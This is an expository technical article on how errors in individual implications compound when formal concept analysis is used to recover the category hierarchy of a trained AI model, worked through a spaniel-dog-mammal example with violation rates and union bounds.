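# How Errors in Individual Implications Compound in a Recovered Category Hierarchy

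## Implications, closure and the hierarchy they generate

Formal concept analysis is a branch of mathematics that builds a hierarchy of categories from a table of objects and their properties. Rudolf Wille introduced the term in 1981, and researchers have since used it in data mining, knowledge management and, more recently, the study of trained AI models. A trained model sorts its inputs into categories, but training doesn't record how those categories relate. A person who knows the model well can reconstruct the relations by confirming general statements, such as "everything the model classifies as a spaniel it also classifies as a dog". A few of these statements determine a whole hierarchy because many others follow from them logically. Each confirmed statement may still have a few exceptions, and these carry over into the statements that follow from it.

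### From a model to a table

The analysis starts with a yes-or-no table. Each row is an item given to the model, such as a photograph or a text. Each column is an attribute, meaning a category or property that the model either assigns to the item or does not.

Models often produce degrees rather than a plain yes or no, so somebody has to choose a cut-off, and moving it changes the resulting table. In *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) gave fill-in-the-blank language models sentence patterns such as "a ___ is an animal that can ___". They read off the probability of each pairing of animal and ability, rescaled the probabilities and counted everything above a threshold as a yes. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, used the models' internal vectors instead, with one direction and one threshold per attribute. On animals, three open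 models from 2023 and 2024 reproduced a reference table with F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 82 to 83%.

One can also ask the model directly. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, gave vision-language models a multiple-choice question about each photograph at every level of a taxonomy. On ImageNet's animal photographs, Qwen3-VL-32B picked the right answer at the most specific level 77.9% of the time, but was right at every level only 59.6% of the time. So in nearly a quarter of the cases where it had the specific category right, it got some broader category wrong. The test itself may account for part of that gap. Li, Zheng and Ling (2026), in *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning*, left out the ImageNet questions because many of the answer options overlap in meaning. But on plants, where biology defines the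 levels, a model they had trained for consistency still got the species right only 74.4% of the time and every level right 63.0% of the time.

"Spaniel implies dog" is therefore an empirical claim when it is about a model, even though it is true of animals. Whether it holds also depends on how one asks the model. In another of their experiments, Li and colleagues trained a model to list a plant's whole classification from a photograph. Among plants whose species it could name, it got the full list right 79% of the time from the photograph alone and 99.5% of the time when the prompt supplied the species. Anyone who fills in a table of this sort should choose the form of the question beforehand and use it throughout.

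An implication, written A → B, is the claim that every item in the table with all the attributes in the premise A also has all those in the conclusion B. One item that has all of A but lacks some attribute in B refutes it. If no item has all of A, the implication holds by default, so implications about rare categories are easy to satisfy on a small table.

### How an expert's answers become rules

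Attribute exploration is the standard procedure for collecting implications from a domain expert. Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2018), in *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries*, describe it as a series of questions of the form "does A imply B in your domain?" The expert confirms the implication or supplies a counterexample, a real item that has A but lacks part of B. Confirmed implications go into a list and counterexamples into a table. Each question concerns an implication that no item in the table contradicts and that does not follow from the confirmed ones. The procedure stops when no such implication remains.

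Suppose the expert is describing an image model, and the table so far holds a rock with no attributes, a lizard that the model labels a vertebrate, and a cat that it labels furred, a vertebrate and a mammal. The cat is the only furred item, so the procedure's next question is whether everything furred is also a vertebrate and a mammal. The expert says no and produces a photograph of a fur coat, which the model labels only as furred. The next, narrower question is whether every furred vertebrate is also a mammal. The expert can think of no exception and says yes. That implication is now a base rule, one that the expert confirmed directly and from which others will follow.

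A counterexample is easier to verify than a yes, because anyone can show the fur coat to the model again. A yes is a claim about every item the model might ever receive, and the expert has seen only some of them. *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration* (2017) states that the classical procedure assumes an expert for the whole attribute set and for any possible object. Nobody meets that standard when the domain is a trained model, and some confirmed rules will have exceptions.

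The closest experiment to this situation uses a language model as the expert. Yang and Lee (2026), in *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*, ran attribute exploration over rare diseases that impair coordination, with small language models from 2024 answering the questions from retrieved text. In one run, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters accepted 404 implications. The software then logged 132 contradictions between accepted implications and particular diseases, but it could not withdraw an implication. Of the implications that Yang and Lee could check against a curated medical table, 15% held. They point out that one missed or extra entry in the table can affect several implication judgments at once, which is a kind of compounding. But they scored the final result and did not trace how the failure rate of each accepted implication affected the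 implications derived from it. They also studied diseases rather than a model's categories.

No published experiment appears to measure how errors in individual implications compound in a hierarchy elicited from a human expert about a model. Current knowledge of this comes from mathematics and from experiments on ordinary datasets.

### Running the rules forward

A small invented example makes the mathematics concrete. An image model assigns five attributes: spaniel (S), dog (D), furred (F), vertebrate (V) and mammal (M). The expert has confirmed three base rules:

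- r1: S → D
- r2: D → F,V
- r3: F,V → M

The closure of a set of attributes is the set obtained by applying the base rules until they add nothing more. Wild (2014), in *The joy of implications, aka pure Horn formulas*, computes it by finding every rule whose premise lies inside the current set, adding the conclusions of those rules, and repeating. Starting from {S}, the first round applies r1 and gives {S, D}. The second applies r2 and gives {S, D, F, V}. In the third round, the set contains both parts of r3's premise, so r3 adds M. A fourth round changes nothing, so the closure of {S} is all five attributes.

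Closure also settles what follows from what. As Wild proves, A → B follows from a set of rules exactly when B lies inside the closure of A. The closure of {D} is {D, F, V, M}, so D → M follows, although the expert never confirmed it. So does S → M. These are derived implications, and they draw on different amounts of the expert's testimony:

| Derived implication | Base rules it uses |
|---|---|
| D → M | r2, r3 |
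| S → M | r1, r2, r3 |

Rules r1 and r2 also imply S → F and S → V. If we also count premises with superfluous attributes, such as "furred spaniel", the three rules commit the expert to 45 separate statements that some set of attributes implies another attribute. The expert confirmed four of these statements, two of which are in r2.

### The nine concepts

A set of attributes is closed when the base rules add nothing to it. Five attributes can form 32 sets, nine of which are closed. Each closed set is one concept of the hierarchy. The right-hand column gives examples of items that might fall under each concept.

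| Closed set | An item with exactly these attributes |
|---|---|
| ∅ (no attributes) | a rock |
| {F} | a fur coat |
| {V} | a lizard |
| {M} | a cartoon whale |
| {F, M} | a plush rabbit |
| {V, M} | a dolphin |
| {F, V, M} | a cat |
| {D, F, V, M} | a poodle |
| {S, D, F, V, M} | a cocker spaniel |

The hierarchy describes how the model labels things. If the model labels the cartoon whale or the plush rabbit a mammal but not a vertebrate, then M → V is false of the model, even though every real mammal is a vertebrate. The expert was therefore right not to confirm it.

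The closed sets, ordered from general to specific, form the concept lattice, which is the recovered hierarchy. A concept with fewer attributes sits above any concept that contains them all. In a lattice, any two concepts have a closest common generalisation and a broadest common specialisation. The generalisation is the set of attributes they share, so for {F, M} and {V, M} it is {M}. The specialisation is the closure of their combined attributes. Combining {F} and {V} gives {F, V}, which is not closed because of r3, so their broadest common specialisation is {F, V, M}. Under these rules, the model has no category of furred vertebrates separate from furred vertebrate mammals.

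A tidy lattice is no evidence that the underlying answers were right, because any yes-or-no table generates one, even a table filled in by coin flips. Xiong's proof that a model's internal vectors yield a lattice uses the vectors only to produce the table, and the rest is a standard result. Two conditions on the rules tie the lattice to the model. Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2017) define them for any table in *On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases*. A set of rules is sound if every rule in it holds in the table, and complete if every implication that holds in the table follows from it. When both conditions are met, the closed sets of the rules are exactly the concepts of the table. An expert who completes an attribute exploration without error produces a set of rules that is sound and complete for the whole domain.

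### Why the basis is so small

A sound and complete set of rules is called a basis, and attribute exploration produces the canonical basis. No basis for the same hierarchy has fewer rules. None of its rules follows from the others, because deleting such a rule would leave every closure unchanged and so give a smaller basis. However, a basis can have more rules than necessary even when none of them follows from the others. For example, splitting r2 into D → F and D → V gives four rules, none of which follows from the rest, although three rules are enough.

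The premises of the canonical basis are the pseudo-closed sets. A set is pseudo-closed if it is not closed but contains the closure of every smaller pseudo-closed set inside it. Here they are {S}, {D} and {F, V}. The set {S, F} is not pseudo-closed, because it contains {S} but not the closure of {S}.

This economy helps the expert, who, as *Abstract Attribute Exploration with Partial Object Descriptions* (2015) puts it, has to validate as few implications as possible. It also removes any cross-check, because no rule follows from the others. A mistaken yes to r2 will not show up as a conflict with r1 or r3.

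In the textbook form of the canonical basis, each rule's conclusion is the full closure of its premise. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023), which extracts rules from the BERT family of language models, shows the conversion on a similar chain, where a → b and b → c become a → a,b,c and b → b,c. An expert following the textbook procedure would therefore have to confirm S → D,F,V,M in a single step, and S → M would be part of a base rule. The running example keeps the short conclusions, which generate the same nine concepts and are closer to how people state such rules.

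The long form would still leave some implications to be derived. For example, the rules "spaniel implies dog" and "dog with a collar implies pet" must be combined to conclude that a spaniel with a collar is a pet. The canonical basis contains no rule with the premise "spaniel with a collar".

### The held-out data

The next step applies the rules to held-out items, which played no part in eliciting or repairing the hierarchy. The example has 10,000 of these items. The model classifies 100 as spaniels, 1,000 as dogs, and 4,000 as both furred and vertebrate.

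| Base rule | Items that satisfy the premise | Items that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| r1: S → D | 100 | 1 |
| r2: D → F,V | 1,000 | 10 |
| r3: F,V → M | 4,000 | 40 |

Strictly, all three rules are false, so the set is not sound for these items. Classical formal concept analysis has no notion of a nearly true rule. Hardly anyone would reject the hierarchy for this reason, because each rule fails on only 1% of the items it applies to, and those failures are a far smaller share of all 10,000 items. But the expert never confirmed S → M, and the counts in the table do not show which items break the rules. The 40 items that break r3 might all be cats, or they might all be spaniels. If three rules each fail on 1% of the items they apply to, what do they guarantee about S → M and about the hierarchy of nine concepts built on them?

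## Measuring how often a single implication fails

The conditional violation rate of an implication is the number of items that break it divided by the number that satisfy its premise. The overall violation rate is the number that break it divided by the total number of items. Only one item breaks r1. It is one of 100 spaniels and one of 10,000 items overall, so r1 has a conditional rate of 1% and an overall rate of 0.01%.

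| Base rule | Share of items that satisfy the premise | Conditional violation rate | Overall violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1: S → D | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| r2: D → F,V | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| r3: F,V → M | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |

The overall rate equals the conditional rate multiplied by the share of items that satisfy the premise. Forty times as many items break r3 as break r1, but only because furred vertebrates are forty times as common as spaniels in these data.

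In data mining, the complement of the conditional rate is called confidence. *Exploration by Confidence* (Borchmann, 2013) defines the confidence of A → B as the probability that a randomly chosen item with all of A also has all of B. All three base rules have a confidence of 99%.

### Rare premises

An item that lacks part of a rule's premise cannot break the rule, so it satisfies the rule vacuously. Of the 10,000 items, 9,900 satisfy r1 vacuously, including all the rocks, lizards and cats. The overall rate counts them as successes, although they provide no evidence about spaniels.

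Suppose the expert had confirmed "every spaniel is a cat" and the model never labels a spaniel a cat. The rule would fail for every spaniel, yet its overall violation rate would be only 1%, because only 1% of the items are spaniels. The overall rate is useful for estimating how many items in a collection will contradict a rule, but drawing a conclusion about a particular spaniel requires the conditional rate.

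When no item satisfies the premise, the conditional rate has a denominator of zero, and Borchmann's definition sets the confidence to 1. This gives an untested rule a perfect score. It is safer to call the rate undefined in that case and always to report the number of items that satisfy the premise. One more failure among the 100 spaniels would have doubled r1's rate, so certifying a rule with a rare premise takes a much larger sample.

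The rate also depends on how the rule is written. An item breaks r2 if it lacks either "furred" or "vertebrate". If six of the ten dogs that break r2 lack only "furred" and the other four lack only "vertebrate", then D → F has a conditional rate of 0.6% and D → V has one of 0.4%. Splitting the rule gives each half a lower failure rate than r2, even though the model hasn't changed.

### What can cause a violation

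An implication may fail because the expert confirmed a false rule. For example, if the model consistently doesn't label hairless breeds "furred", r2 misdescribes the model for a whole kind of dog. The failure may also be an isolated exception to a rule that otherwise describes the model well, such as a poodle in thick fog that the model labels a dog but not a vertebrate. Or the model may have assigned the attribute, and whoever filled in the table recorded it wrongly.

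The hairless dogs and the poodle in the fog are all counterexamples to r2, but only the hairless dogs are predictable ones. The next hairless dog will probably break the rule too, so a collection with many of them will have a far higher violation rate than the held-out data.

The violation rate alone does not show whether counterexamples are errors in the data or real exceptions. Borchmann's *Axiomatizing ℰℒ⊥gfp-General Concept Inclusions in the Presence of Untrusted Individuals* gives an example from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. The rule that anything with a child is a person had 2,547 positive examples and four counterexamples, a conditional violation rate of 0.16%. All four were errors in the data. The paper also mentions the rule that birds fly, which has few counterexamples too, but penguins and ostriches are real exceptions.

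*Interactive Error Correction in Implicative Theories* (Kuznetsov and Revenko, 2014) distinguishes two classes of error in a row of the table. In Class 1, the row lacks an attribute that its other attributes imply, as when a poodle's row omits "vertebrate". In Class 2, the row contains an attribute that the others exclude. One of the paper's examples is a quadrangle recorded as having all sides equal and at least three different sides. Ordinary implications cover only the attributes an item must have, so Kuznetsov and Revenko add rules with negative conclusions to catch Class 2 errors.

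The three base rules have no negative conclusions, but a surplus attribute can still make an object violate one. If the table wrongly lists a lizard as furred, the lizard has F and V without M and appears to break r3. Adding "mammal" to its row would remove the violation but introduce a second error.

Kuznetsov and Revenko point out that a single such error can drastically change an exact set of rules, and that adding correct data afterwards doesn't help, because the bad row remains a counterexample. A violation rate is more robust, since one misread row among 4,000 furred vertebrates changes r3's conditional rate by only 0.025 percentage points. An error that recurs across many rows can still distort the rate.

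### How reading errors change the rate

Reading an attribute can go wrong, especially when somebody has to infer it from a language model's answers or internal vectors.

Suppose a model follows r3 perfectly and treats all 4,000 furred vertebrates as mammals. The reading procedure misses "mammal" on 2% of the items that have it and makes no other mistakes. It will record about 80 of the 4,000 as non-mammals, so r3 will show a conditional violation rate of about 2%, twice the rate in the running example, even though the model never violates it.

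Missed attributes inflate the apparent failure rate more when a rule has a longer conclusion. If r2 is true of every dog but the procedure misses "furred" and "vertebrate" independently on 2% of dogs each, the apparent failure rate is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. In the textbook form of the canonical basis, the rule for spaniels concludes D, F, V and M. If the procedure misses each of these independently at the same 2% rate, the apparent failure rate is 1 − 0.98⁴, or nearly 8%.

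For a rule with one conclusion attribute and a correctly read premise, real violations and reading errors combine as follows:

observed rate = v(1 − s) + (1 − v)m

Here v is the true conditional violation rate. Among items that satisfy the premise, the miss rate m is the share of those with the conclusion attribute on which the procedure fails to record it, and s is the share of those without the attribute on which the procedure records it anyway. The first term counts real violations that the procedure detects, and the second counts false alarms.

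One can solve the equation for v, but the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the estimate of m. Suppose the observed rate is 3% and s is zero. A miss rate of 2% then implies a true violation rate of about 1%, while a miss rate of 2.5% implies about 0.5%, so an error of half a percentage point in m can halve the estimate of v.

When the procedure misses a premise attribute, by contrast, the item drops out of the count. If it overlooks 2% of spaniels at random, the expected conditional rate stays the same. But if it tends to overlook odd-looking spaniels, it may lose the ones that the model fails to label as dogs, which would make r1 look better than it is.

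Wrongly recording a premise attribute can distort the measured failure rate much more, especially when the premise is rare. Suppose r1 has no exceptions, and the procedure records "spaniel" on one in a thousand of the 9,900 items that are not spaniels. That adds about ten items. If the mistakes are spread evenly, about nine of the ten are not dogs, so the table shows nine violations among 110 apparent spaniels, a rate of 8%. For r3, the same error rate would add six items to 4,000 and could raise the conditional rate to 0.15% at most. Real mistakes would probably distort r1's rate less, because a procedure is more likely to confuse a spaniel with another dog than with a rock, and other dogs satisfy the rule's conclusion.

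Adjusting the cut-off does not solve the problem, because "dog" is the conclusion of r1 and part of the premise of r2. A stricter cut-off misses more dogs and so creates apparent violations of r1. A looser one admits more non-dogs, which can appear to violate r2. Combining several readings involves a similar trade-off. Xiong and Staab either averaged the probabilities from their sentence patterns or took the highest. Taking the highest means that a high probability from one pattern can be enough to assign an attribute, which should reduce missed attributes but add false ones.

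### How accurate the readings are

Xiong tried to recover attributes from language models' internal vectors in five domains of WordNet, including animals. WordNet is a database of English that records which things are kinds of which others. For each attribute, Xiong chose the direction that best separated items with the attribute from items without it, and put the threshold halfway between the two groups' averages. The ranges below cover the three open models Xiong tested, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters.

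| Domain | Items | Attributes | F1 for attributes | F1 for category order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 81.8–83.2% | 72.1–77.1% |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 81.7–83.2% | 57.1–71.4% |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 78.2–80.1% | 62.0–75.6% |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 69.7–71.5% | 61.8–68.3% |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 74.1–75.4% | 61.1–69.6% |

Random directions scored only 45 to 50% on attributes, so the vectors clearly contain the information, but these readings are far too inaccurate to test a rule against a 1% threshold. The scores are averages over many attributes and do not give the miss rate for any one of them. If a procedure recovers an attribute with a recall of 83%, it misses that attribute on 17% of the items that have it, and a true rule with that attribute as its conclusion would show about 17% violations. Testing a rule at 1% requires a miss rate well below 1%, because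 otherwise these false violations will be enough to reach the threshold.

It is also unclear how much of the shortfall is reading error. Xiong used another language model, GPT-4o, to choose the attributes and fill in the reference table. A mismatch with that table may mean that the reading from the direction was wrong, that the model actually classifies the item differently, or that GPT-4o was wrong. Xiong also fitted the directions to GPT-4o's labels, so the readings may repeat some of GPT-4o's mistakes and be counted as correct.

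The category order scored lower than the attributes for all three models in every domain. Compounding errors could explain this, but the comparison doesn't show that they do, because Xiong inferred the order from graded attribute scores rather than from the yes-or-no table, and compared it with WordNet rather than with GPT-4o's labels.

Among Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones did slightly better on animals, plants and food, and much better on events and cognition. The three models in the table are old, so their scores are a poor guide to how accurately one could read a current model.

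### Finding the cause of a violation

The easiest check is to read the same items again. If the procedure involves chance, as when a language model samples its answers, some violations will disappear. A fixed direction and threshold will return the same answer every time, so repeating the reading can't detect their systematic errors.

When readings are repeated, one should compare the results item by item. Kriegel (2017), in *Probabilistic Implicational Bases in FCA and Probabilistic Bases of GCIs in EL⊥*, treats each round of observation as a separate table and defines a rule's probability as the weighted share of tables in which the rule has no exception. This probability can be lower or higher than the rule's confidence. In one of Kriegel's examples, with two objects and two equally weighted tables, a rule has a probability of 1/2 and a confidence of 3/4 over the pooled observations. In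 another, the probability is 1/2 and the confidence is 1/3. With thousands of items, the probability is of little use for this purpose. If a procedure misses "mammal" at random on 2% of 4,000 furred vertebrates, nearly every round will contain an exception to r3, so the rule's probability will be close to zero even if the model follows the rule perfectly. The items that break the rule in every round are more informative.

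Reading the attribute with a second, different method can catch systematic errors. For example, if the first method used internal vectors, the second could ask the model directly. If each method misses "mammal" on 2% of items and their errors are independent, both will miss it on 0.04%. Among 4,000 furred vertebrates that the model treats as mammals, the expected number of misses falls from 80 with one method to fewer than two shared by both. Methods that fail on the same difficult images will provide much less protection.

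The second reader should also check a random sample of items that appear to obey the rule. Rechecking only the apparent violations can remove false alarms but cannot find violations that the first reader missed, so the corrected rate will tend to be too low. The running example assumes that such checks have confirmed all the recorded attributes, so its 1% rates are properties of the model.

The expert then reviews the remaining violations and can say whether they belong to a kind of item that the rule overlooked. New items of that kind can test the answer. For example, if several of the ten dogs that break r2 are hairless, one can collect fifty new photographs of hairless dogs. If the model labels fewer than half of them "furred", the expert confirmed a false rule. If it labels nearly all of them "furred", the original failures were isolated exceptions.

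Kuznetsov and Revenko also use an expert, but to find errors in the data. Their method compares a new row with the existing ones to find implications that the existing rows support and the new row breaks. The expert then judges whether these implications are true. If the expert accepts one, the new row must contain an error.

They tested how well such questions locate errors by planting one to three errors in rows from three public datasets, running 1,000 trials per setting. A trial succeeded only if a single question identified every planted error. With one error, the success rate was between 55% and 79%, depending on the dataset. With three, it fell to between 7% and 25%, although a user who corrected one error at a time could do better.

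The method assumes that the expert is always right, so it cannot determine whether r2 is true of the model. Because the expert has already confirmed r2, the method would classify the rows of all ten dogs that violate it as faulty. When the domain is a trained model, a correctly read label that violates r2 is evidence that the expert is wrong.

Borchmann's work makes more allowance for real exceptions. In ordinary attribute exploration, one bad row can prevent the expert from seeing a useful rule. *Exploration by Confidence* therefore also presents rules with some counterexamples in the initial data if their confidence is above a chosen threshold. The expert can confirm such a rule or reject it by giving a genuine counterexample. *Learning Terminological Knowledge with High Confidence from Erroneous Data* (Borchmann, 2014) likewise uses an expert to distinguish errors from rare but valid counterexamples.

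Borchmann's paper on untrusted individuals divides the data into items known to be correct and items that may contain errors. A rule may have exceptions among the doubtful items, up to a set share, but none among the trusted ones. All three base rules fail by that standard, because rereading has turned their exceptions into trusted counterexamples. Borchmann's threshold allows for errors in the data, whereas accepting r1, r2 and r3 at 1% allows for a model that does not quite follow them. Borchmann notes that an implication can follow logically from rules that all reach the required confidence and still fall below it, and this holds under either reading of the threshold.

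## Bounding the error of a derived implication over all items

The expert never confirmed S → M, but at most 0.51% of all items can break it, whichever items break the three base rules. An item breaks S → M if the model labels it a spaniel but not a mammal. If such an item obeyed all three base rules, the model would label it a dog by r1, furred and a vertebrate by r2, and a mammal by r3. Since the model does not label it a mammal, the item must break at least one of the rules. One item breaks r1, ten break r2 and 40 break r3, so at most 51 of the 10,000 items can break S → M.

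The argument works for any derived implication. An item that obeys a set of rules also obeys everything that follows from them, so an item that breaks A → B must break at least one of the rules in its derivation. If those rules have overall violation rates ε₁, ε₂, …, εₖ, then:

overall violation rate of A → B ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

An item that breaks several rules appears in the sum several times, which can only make the sum too large. This step is the union bound.

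Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the bound with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. If their lengths stand for the probabilities of two premises, the overlap is the probability that both are true. The chance that at least one is false is therefore at most 0.3, the sum of their individual chances of being false (0.1 and 0.2). Any conclusion that follows from the two premises together is at least as probable as the overlap.

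Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, proves the bound not just for implications but for any logically valid derivation from statements that each hold with a known probability. Ge and Juba (2026), in *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning*, restate it for rules about objects, such as "every squirrel is grey". They define probabilities over whole situations, so this rule is 90% valid if at least 90% of situations contain no squirrel of another colour. Similarly, when a photograph shows several animals and the model labels each one, one has to decide whether an item is a photograph or an animal before adding any error rates.

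All the rates must also come from the same collection of items. If r1's rate came from photographs of dog shows and r3's from photographs of zoos, their sum would not bound the derived implication's error rate. Conditional rates cannot be added this way either. If three rules each fail on 1% of the items they apply to, S → M may still fail for more than 3% of spaniels.

Anyone who has the held-out items can count the exceptions to S → M directly. The bound is useful when only the base rules' rates are available, or when there are too many derived implications to check each one. The three base rules generate 45 statements, and the number of possible premises doubles with each new attribute.

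### Tracing a derivation

To apply the bound, one needs to know which rules a derivation uses. The closure procedure provides this with a little extra bookkeeping. Start from the premise, apply the rules round by round, and record which rule first adds each attribute. For S → M, the record looks like this:

| Attribute | Rule that first adds it | Attributes that the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| D | r1 | S |
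| F | r2 | D |
| V | r2 | D |
| M | r3 | F, V |

The next step is to trace backwards from the conclusion. Rule r3 added M and requires F and V. Rule r2 added F and V and requires D. Rule r1 added D and requires S, which was there at the start. The derivation therefore uses r1, r2 and r3, whose overall rates add up to 0.51%. For D → M, the trace stops at D and the bound is 0.5%. For "every furred vertebrate spaniel is a mammal", it stops after r3 and the bound is 0.4%.

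The bound includes each rule's rate once, however often the derivation uses the rule. In the derivation of M written out as a tree, r1 and r2 each appear twice, once for F and once for V. Adding a rate for every appearance double-counts the 11 items that break r1 or r2 and gives 0.62%.

Counting a rule every time it is used can make the bound much looser in a deeper hierarchy. Suppose one rule derives two attributes from a first, another derives a fourth from those two together, and ten such pairs of rules are chained together. The full derivation tree uses these 20 rules 3,069 times. If each rule has an overall violation rate of 0.1%, counting distinct rules gives a bound of 2%. Counting every use gives 307%, which is uninformative because a violation rate can't exceed 100%.

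When several rules can add the same attribute, the first one applied may not give the smallest sum. Every complete derivation gives a valid bound, so one can try the alternatives and keep the lowest bound.

Rules outside the derivation do not affect the bound, so someone who cares about a single conclusion can test only the rules it needs. *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning* (Juba, 2019) automates this by searching backwards from the conclusion and accepting an intermediate statement as a rule when the data support it. Ge and Juba's 2026 paper extends the method to general rules about objects. Both versions can work with data with missing values.

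Missing values can hide violations. If the data do not record whether the model labelled a dog furred, nobody can tell whether that dog breaks r2. Ge and Juba use a parameter η, the smallest probability that a violation shows up in the recorded data. The true overall violation rate is then at most the observed rate divided by η. If at least 80% of the violations of each rule show up in the data, an observed sum of 0.51% means a true rate of at most about 0.64%.

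### When the violation rate can reach the sum

The sum might seem pessimistic because it allows for every exception to a base rule also being an exception to the derived implication. In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), Adams and Levine investigated when this can happen. They define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. For an implication and a randomly chosen item, this is the overall violation rate.

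The first theorem is the sum bound. The second is a partial converse that applies when every premise is essential, meaning that the conclusion does not follow without it. In that case, some distribution makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1.

All three base rules are essential to S → M, and three kinds of item show how its violation rate could reach 0.51%:

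| Attributes of the item | The only base rule it breaks |
|---|---|
| S | r1 |
| S, D | r2 |
| S, D, F, V | r3 |

Each of these items is a spaniel without "mammal", so each also breaks S → M. The single exception to r1 could be of the first kind, the ten exceptions to r2 of the second, and the 40 exceptions to r3 of the third. The held-out data contain 100 spaniels, so all 51 exceptions could be different spaniels.

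Juba's 2012 paper uses the same construction to show that the bound on the chance of breaking at least one rule cannot be improved without knowing more about the distribution. For each rule that does not follow from the others, the paper takes a case that breaks only that rule and gives it a probability equal to the rule's permitted failure rate. The remaining probability goes to a case that obeys every rule. No case breaks more than one rule, so the chance of breaking at least one is exactly the sum of these failure rates.

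In a long enough derivation, the bound becomes useless. Edgington's example is a lottery with a million tickets. Each statement that a particular ticket will not win is almost certain, but together they imply that no ticket will win, which is almost certainly false. Adams and Levine point out that 1/ε essential premises, each with uncertainty ε, can leave the conclusion with no guaranteed probability. At an overall violation rate of 0.1% per rule, that would take a thousand distinct rules.

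### How redundancy lowers the bound

When a conclusion follows from its premises in more than one way, a single false premise need not make it false. Adams and Levine's simplest example has three premises and the conclusion that at least two of them are true. Any two of the premises prove it. If each premise has uncertainty ε, a proof from one pair bounds the conclusion's uncertainty by 2ε.

The conclusion is false only if at least two premises are false at once. Suppose each of the three premises is false in 10 of 100 cases, for 30 failures in all. Each false conclusion requires at least two of these failures, so the conclusion can be false in at most 15 cases, a bound of 1.5ε.

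The general method uses essential sets of premises. A set is essential if the conclusion no longer follows once all its members are removed, and an essential set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is essential. In the example, no single premise is essential, but each of the three pairs is. If the conclusion is false, every premise in at least one minimal essential set must be false.

Finding the worst case is then a problem in linear programming, which means maximising a sum subject to linear limits. Let pⱼ be the share of cases in which exactly the premises in the j-th minimal essential set are false:

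- Maximise p₁ + p₂ + … + pₛ, the share of cases in which the conclusion is false.
- For each premise i, the total of pⱼ over the essential sets that contain it must be at most εᵢ.
- No pⱼ can be negative, and their total cannot exceed 1.

This version assumes that all the premises can be true together. Base rules always meet that condition, because an item with every attribute breaks none of them.

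Giving each premise a weight also yields a bound. If the weights in every minimal essential set add up to at least 1, the error of the conclusion is at most w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + wₙεₙ. This holds because whenever the conclusion is false, all the premises in some essential set fail, so the weights of the failed premises add up to at least 1. The smallest such bound, capped at 100%, is exactly the worst-case error.

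For S → M, each base rule forms an essential set by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the bound is the ordinary sum. In the example with three premises, weights of ½ satisfy all three pairs and give a bound of 1.5ε. Other weights may give a tighter bound when the premises are unequally reliable. With uncertainties of 1%, 1% and 5%, equal weights of ½ give 3.5%, while weights of 1, 1 and 0 give 2%.

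Redundant premises can give a useful bound on a conclusion's error even when the simple sum of their uncertainties does not. Adams and Levine imagine a survey of 1,000 people in which every answer is "Democrat" and each answer has a 2% chance of being wrong. The conclusion is that more than 900 of them are Democrats. Any single proof needs 901 answers, whose uncertainties add up to far more than 100%. But the conclusion is false only if at least 100 answers are wrong, and the expected number of wrong answers is 20, so the chance that it is false is at most 20%, however the errors are related.

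### Adding a second route to a hierarchy

The base rules in the running example contain no redundancy of this kind. Each attribute appears in the conclusion of only one rule, so every derived implication has one derivation, and every rule in that derivation is needed. Attribute exploration tends to produce hierarchies like this because it leaves out unnecessary rules.

A minimal basis can still imply the same label for some items in two ways. If its rules include "spaniels are dogs" and "poodles are dogs", either rule implies that an item the model labels both a spaniel and a poodle is a dog. If the model doesn't label that item a dog, the item breaks both rules, so the share of all items that fail this way is at most the smaller of the two rules' violation rates.

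One can also create a second route by testing an implication that the basis leaves out. Suppose somebody checks D → M on the same held-out items and finds that only two of the 1,000 dogs are not mammals, an overall violation rate of 0.02%. S → M now follows from r1 and D → M alone:

| Derivation of S → M | Bound on its overall violation rate |
|---|---|
| r1, r2, r3 | 0.51% |
| r1, D → M | 0.03% |

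The bound falls from 51 items to three. The rates of the base rules allowed for all 40 exceptions to r3 being dogs, but the new test shows that at most two are. Adding D → M to the rules therefore adds evidence, although it changes no closure or concept because it already followed from r2 and r3.

The improvement comes from measuring D → M separately. If D → M were instead derived from r2 and r3, its error bound would be their combined 0.5%, and the second route would again give 0.51%.

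Implications near the middle of a hierarchy are good candidates for such tests because many derivations can share them. Testing D → M tightens the bound for spaniels, poodles and every other breed whose derivation of "mammal" goes through "dog". It can also use 1,000 dogs, whereas a direct test of S → M can use only 100 spaniels.

Extra tests do not always improve the bound. Adams and Levine consider ordering several quantities by comparing every pair. Concluding that a₁ < a₂ < a₃ requires comparing a₁ with a₂ and a₂ with a₃. Knowing that a₁ < a₃ does not lower the worst-case uncertainty, because it cannot replace either comparison. Similarly, finding that nearly all spaniels are mammals cannot improve the bound on S → D.

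### What independence would add

The bounds so far hold for every possible pattern of failures, including very unlikely ones. Assuming that failures are independent gives much lower figures. Suppose each of the three premises in Adams and Levine's example has an uncertainty of 10%. The worst-case uncertainty of the conclusion is 15%. If the premises fail independently, it is 2.8%, the sum of a 2.7% chance that exactly two fail and a 0.1% chance that all three do. To reach 15%, the premises must always fail in pairs, which is an extreme form of dependence.

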